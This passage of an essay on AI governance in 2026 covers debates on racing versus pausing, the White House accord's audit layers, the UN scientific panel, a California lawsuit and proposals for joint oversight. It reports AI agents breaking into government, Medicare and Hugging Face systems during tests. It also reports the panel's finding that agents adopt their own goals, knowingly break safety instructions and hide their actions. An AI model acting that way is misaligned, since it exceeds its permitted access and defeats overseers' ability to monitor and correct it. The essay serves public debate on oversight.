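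Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on 28 November that Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for America to dominate AI, since both hold that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should get there first. He cited an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander himself distinguished logical debate, which favours people who are right, from violence, which works equally well for anybody. Buterin argued that a lead in AI is like violence in this respect. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same, and he suspects that in many conflicts both sides have equally good reason to think they are right.

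The history of the AI companies supports him. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns. Each group believed it would be more responsible than the company it was worried about, and each became another competitor.

Alexander answered that he favours a mutual pause and objects only to one side surrendering when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers a different comparison, in which Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens'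 militia or arrest it too.

Pace's comparison is closer in one important way, because a company building superintelligence exposes everyone to a danger they did not accept, while Ukraine's army defends people against an attack. But Mexico has a government that can arrest both sides, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger when applied to an employee wondering whether to resign than to a government that could restrain all the companies within its borders.

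The AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes a middle course in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no other company follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but not all of it. Irving prefers this to a promise to pause once others do, because keeping that promise would require acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies rarely do.

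Even if Plan C worked as Alexander hopes, a few companies, or possibly one, would for a time have an obedient superintelligence that nobody else could match. Several of nonplus's routes begin from that situation. The plan reduces the danger from careless companies by relying on the careful ones, and on their governments, not to use that advantage.

### Aligned AI or a small ruling group

Some people would rather have an aligned AI in charge than 25 humans. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so. People who seize power tend to be ruthless, and some enjoy cruelty, while an AI might have no reason to be cruel. But nearly every dictator has wanted subjects to rule over, and a misaligned AI might not. If even an AI that seized power could be better than a dictator, an aligned AI that people had chosen looks better still.

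The usual reply is that the people who instruct the AI are the small group. According to Forethought, a privately built AI would by default be aligned either to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. Aligning it to the chief executive would likely produce autocracy in practice. Aligning it to the company's governance is safer, but the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. Putting such an AI in charge of a country would still leave a few people in control, and might make them harder to identify.

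This reply holds against an AI that follows orders, but it is weaker against one with settled values, which would refuse its makers' later commands as readily as anyone else's. Its makers would be more like people who write a constitution and cannot amend it afterwards. They would still choose its values, and nobody else could correct a bad choice.

In the earlier handover calculation, human rule was worth 60, a good AI 100 and a bad one 0, so an irreversible handover needed a 60% chance of a good AI. If human rule has a 23% chance of turning into rule by a few, worth only 10, its average value falls to 48.5 (0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 10), and a handover looks worthwhile once the AI is about 49% likely to be good.

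But a small group could also capture the handover by secretly choosing the AI's aims. If that is also 23% likely and leads to a result worth 10, the threshold returns to 60%. The danger of rule by a few is therefore a reason to prefer rule by AI only if an AI government would be harder to capture than a human one. It might be, if rival companies and governments had all inspected the AI and none could change it alone. A handover arranged by one company, or by one company and a president, would be much easier to capture.

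## The White House accord and other attempts at public control

Outside inspection would make it harder for a small group to take control of powerful AI, but the leading US companies are largely arranging their own inspections. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models and hire outside auditors, who will report to the companies' own boards. By the end of November, the United Nations (UN) also had a scientific panel on AI, campaigners had asked a California court to stop the companies, and Dario Amodei had suggested that democratic governments might oversee the technology together.

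### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the accord. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Despite its title, the accord covers AI that already exists. Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

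Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
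3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's test environment would let a model reach the internet. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells the managers to fix the problem. If the managers persuade the committee that the fix can wait until after the next release, people outside the company may never hear about it.

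The accord sets no penalty for a breach. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" but did not name any. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without specifying its members or powers. Ordinary law might help a little, since a company that falsely told customers an auditor had approved its model could be sued for deception, though not for the weak controls themselves.

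The board committees will also vary in independence. OpenAI's existing safety committee can delay a release, whereas Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him.

### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

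| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. The last commitment is even weaker, since the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

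Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Accounting had the same problem. The auditor Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its misleading accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. AI auditors have no such board, and no settled rules comparable to those accountants follow.

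The government has not yet worked out its own position on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's AI task force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. If that period is counted from 15 October, it ends around 12 February, almost two weeks after the companies should have their own minimum standards in place.

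### The case for voluntary promises

Vance said at the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

Speed is probably the best argument for their approach. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Companies also know their models better than any official, and they can change a standard in a week if a new model makes it obsolete. The six agreed to meet regularly to make such changes.

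They also have a commercial reason to be careful. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Huang said "safety is how trust is earned." A hospital won't keep paying for an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. But this motive is weaker when the victim isn't a customer, and the worst accidents could harm billions of people who never bought anything from the company responsible.

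The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", but they did not all mean the same thing by this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who called the accord "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei had met the Senate majority leader the day before with suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. The accord will have been a useful first step if it leads to such a bill, but it could leave the public worse protected than no accord would if legislators treat it as a reason not to pass one.

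### Görgen's criticism

James Görgen, who writes about technology policy, argues that the accord gave authority over AI to the companies that had failed to control it. OpenAI's agents, for example, accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator in mid-2026, and OpenAI did not notice until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox.

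The accord might have prevented some of these failures. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests, and were told that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. An auditor who reported directly to the board could have raised the problem there without going through those managers. Transluce's discovery also suggests that outsiders notice things a company misses. But none of the four layers requires a company to tell its victims, so Australia might have waited just as long to be told.

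OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may soon write the rules for reporting incidents as well. Görgen reports that they have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set those rules and which they hope to launch by early 2027. The objection is that no public body would have to approve what they wrote. Engineers from industry help write technical standards in many fields, and it would be foolish to exclude them here.

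Görgen also complains that governments of the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, can only watch. He is right that they had no part in the accord, but neither did Australia, a rich American ally whose health system had just suffered an intrusion. The US government was the only one involved, and Congress didn't vote on the accord.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

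The UN has tried to include everybody else. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the panel's 40 experts were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The United States insisted on a recorded vote before the appointments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that the United States lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side.

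The panel is far more varied than the six signatories of the accord, who are all men running American companies. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the list of members reflects geographical representation and gender balance. At least four nominations were from sub-Saharan Africa (Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda), compared with two from the United States. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

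Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel publicly criticised OpenAI that same week despite those ties, though a donor might want a panel to focus on some dangers and neglect others. The resolution that created the panel didn't settle who would write its procedures. Member states decide on such rules for the UN's climate panel, including those on conflicts of interest.

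The AI panel has no power over companies or governments. Its annual reports are "non-prescriptive", which means they can describe a danger but not recommend what to do about it. They also exclude military uses of AI, though several of the ways a few people might seize control depend on AI soldiers. But the panel reports every year, and neither governments nor the UN can change its findings. The climate panel takes six or seven years per cycle, and governments review its drafts and approve its summaries. Governments may find it easier to ignore the AI panel's findings, however, because they never agreed to them.

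The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. The panel's main warning to policymakers is that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Governments can discuss such evidence at the dialogue, but it can't make binding rules.

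In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's findings. People had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents even now.

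### The November lawsuit

On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Neither the accord nor the UN attempts to do this. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

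California's unusually broad unfair competition law lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, and "unfair" can cover conduct that no other law forbids. The leaders' warnings are also unusual evidence. Few companies tell investors, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, that their technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The nonprofits still face serious obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law normally has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the main harm is a disaster that hasn't happened. The companies can argue that giving a warning is honest, not unfair. A judge may hesitate to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to allow, and might prefer a narrower order, such as one on testing. By early December the case was only three weeks old, too soon to expect a decision.

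Görgen mentions a narrower case, in which a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the break-in at Hugging Face. This case may have a better chance because the break-in has already happened. A win could make careless testing expensive, though it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Amodei's suggestion of joint oversight

In a September interview, CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he might give it "to the right combination of governments", then backed away from "handing over" and spoke of oversight or joint governance by elected governments. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. That fear is sensible because most of the 23% estimate for extreme power concentration comes from scenarios involving a head of government.

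Lovely doubts that Amodei would ever accept a fully subordinate position, and asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The comparison is fair about Amodei's own standing, but it isn't an argument against joint oversight. If joint oversight is a good plan, governments could impose it whether or not he agreed.

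The other democracies might have little say in such an alliance, because Anthropic is an American company and Washington could overrule them or seize the company's models. They do have some leverage, because the most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use machines from the Netherlands. They might trade a steady supply for a right to inspect models or veto a release. Amodei did not say which powers he had in mind. An alliance of democracies would also exclude most of humanity.

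### Three questions for each arrangement

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis if people did not accept its right to decide. He uses legitimacy in the descriptive sense, meaning whether people actually accept that right, and proposes three principles for earning it. Institutions that people already recognise should write the rules. The rules and the reasons for decisions should be public, in a form that people find familiar and credible. People should be able to challenge a decision before someone impartial who can correct it.

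| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Are reasons public? | Can outsiders challenge decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | The promises are, but audit reports go to boards | No |
| UN panel | The General Assembly set its terms, but it makes no rules for companies | Yes | Governments can question the co-chairs |
| Lawsuit | California's legislature and courts | Yes, in court rulings | Yes, and either side can appeal |
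| Joint oversight | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The companies wrote the accord for themselves, though Trump compared it to a constitution. Abiri discusses a similar case, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts much as a court would. He thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company's power to make them. The same is true of the accord's auditors and committees, and of the companies' public consultations. Trump's signature gives the accord some link to an elected office, but Americans usually expect Congress to make the rules for an industry, and people in other countries elected neither Trump nor Congress.

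Secrecy would be the easiest fault to fix. The companies could publish each audit's main findings in plain language and leave out details that would help a hacker, such as how a model escaped.

Only the lawsuit lets outsiders make a company answer them, and its scope is narrow. A judge will consider whether the companies broke California law, not whether humanity wants superintelligence. The UN panel can examine the wider dangers, but it can't make anyone act on its findings. It does fairly well on Abiri's principles partly because it has no power that people could resent. His test is therefore incomplete as a test of public control, because an institution could have everyone's trust and still be unable to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability couldn't stop one either without an enforcer.

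Congress could go further than the accord's signatories have by requiring companies to send audit reports to a public agency, letting the agency delay a release, and letting courts review the agency's decisions. The six companies would have little basis for objecting in principle, because they wrote that such steps may one day belong in law. But Australians would still depend on an American agency to tell them if an American model had broken into their health system.
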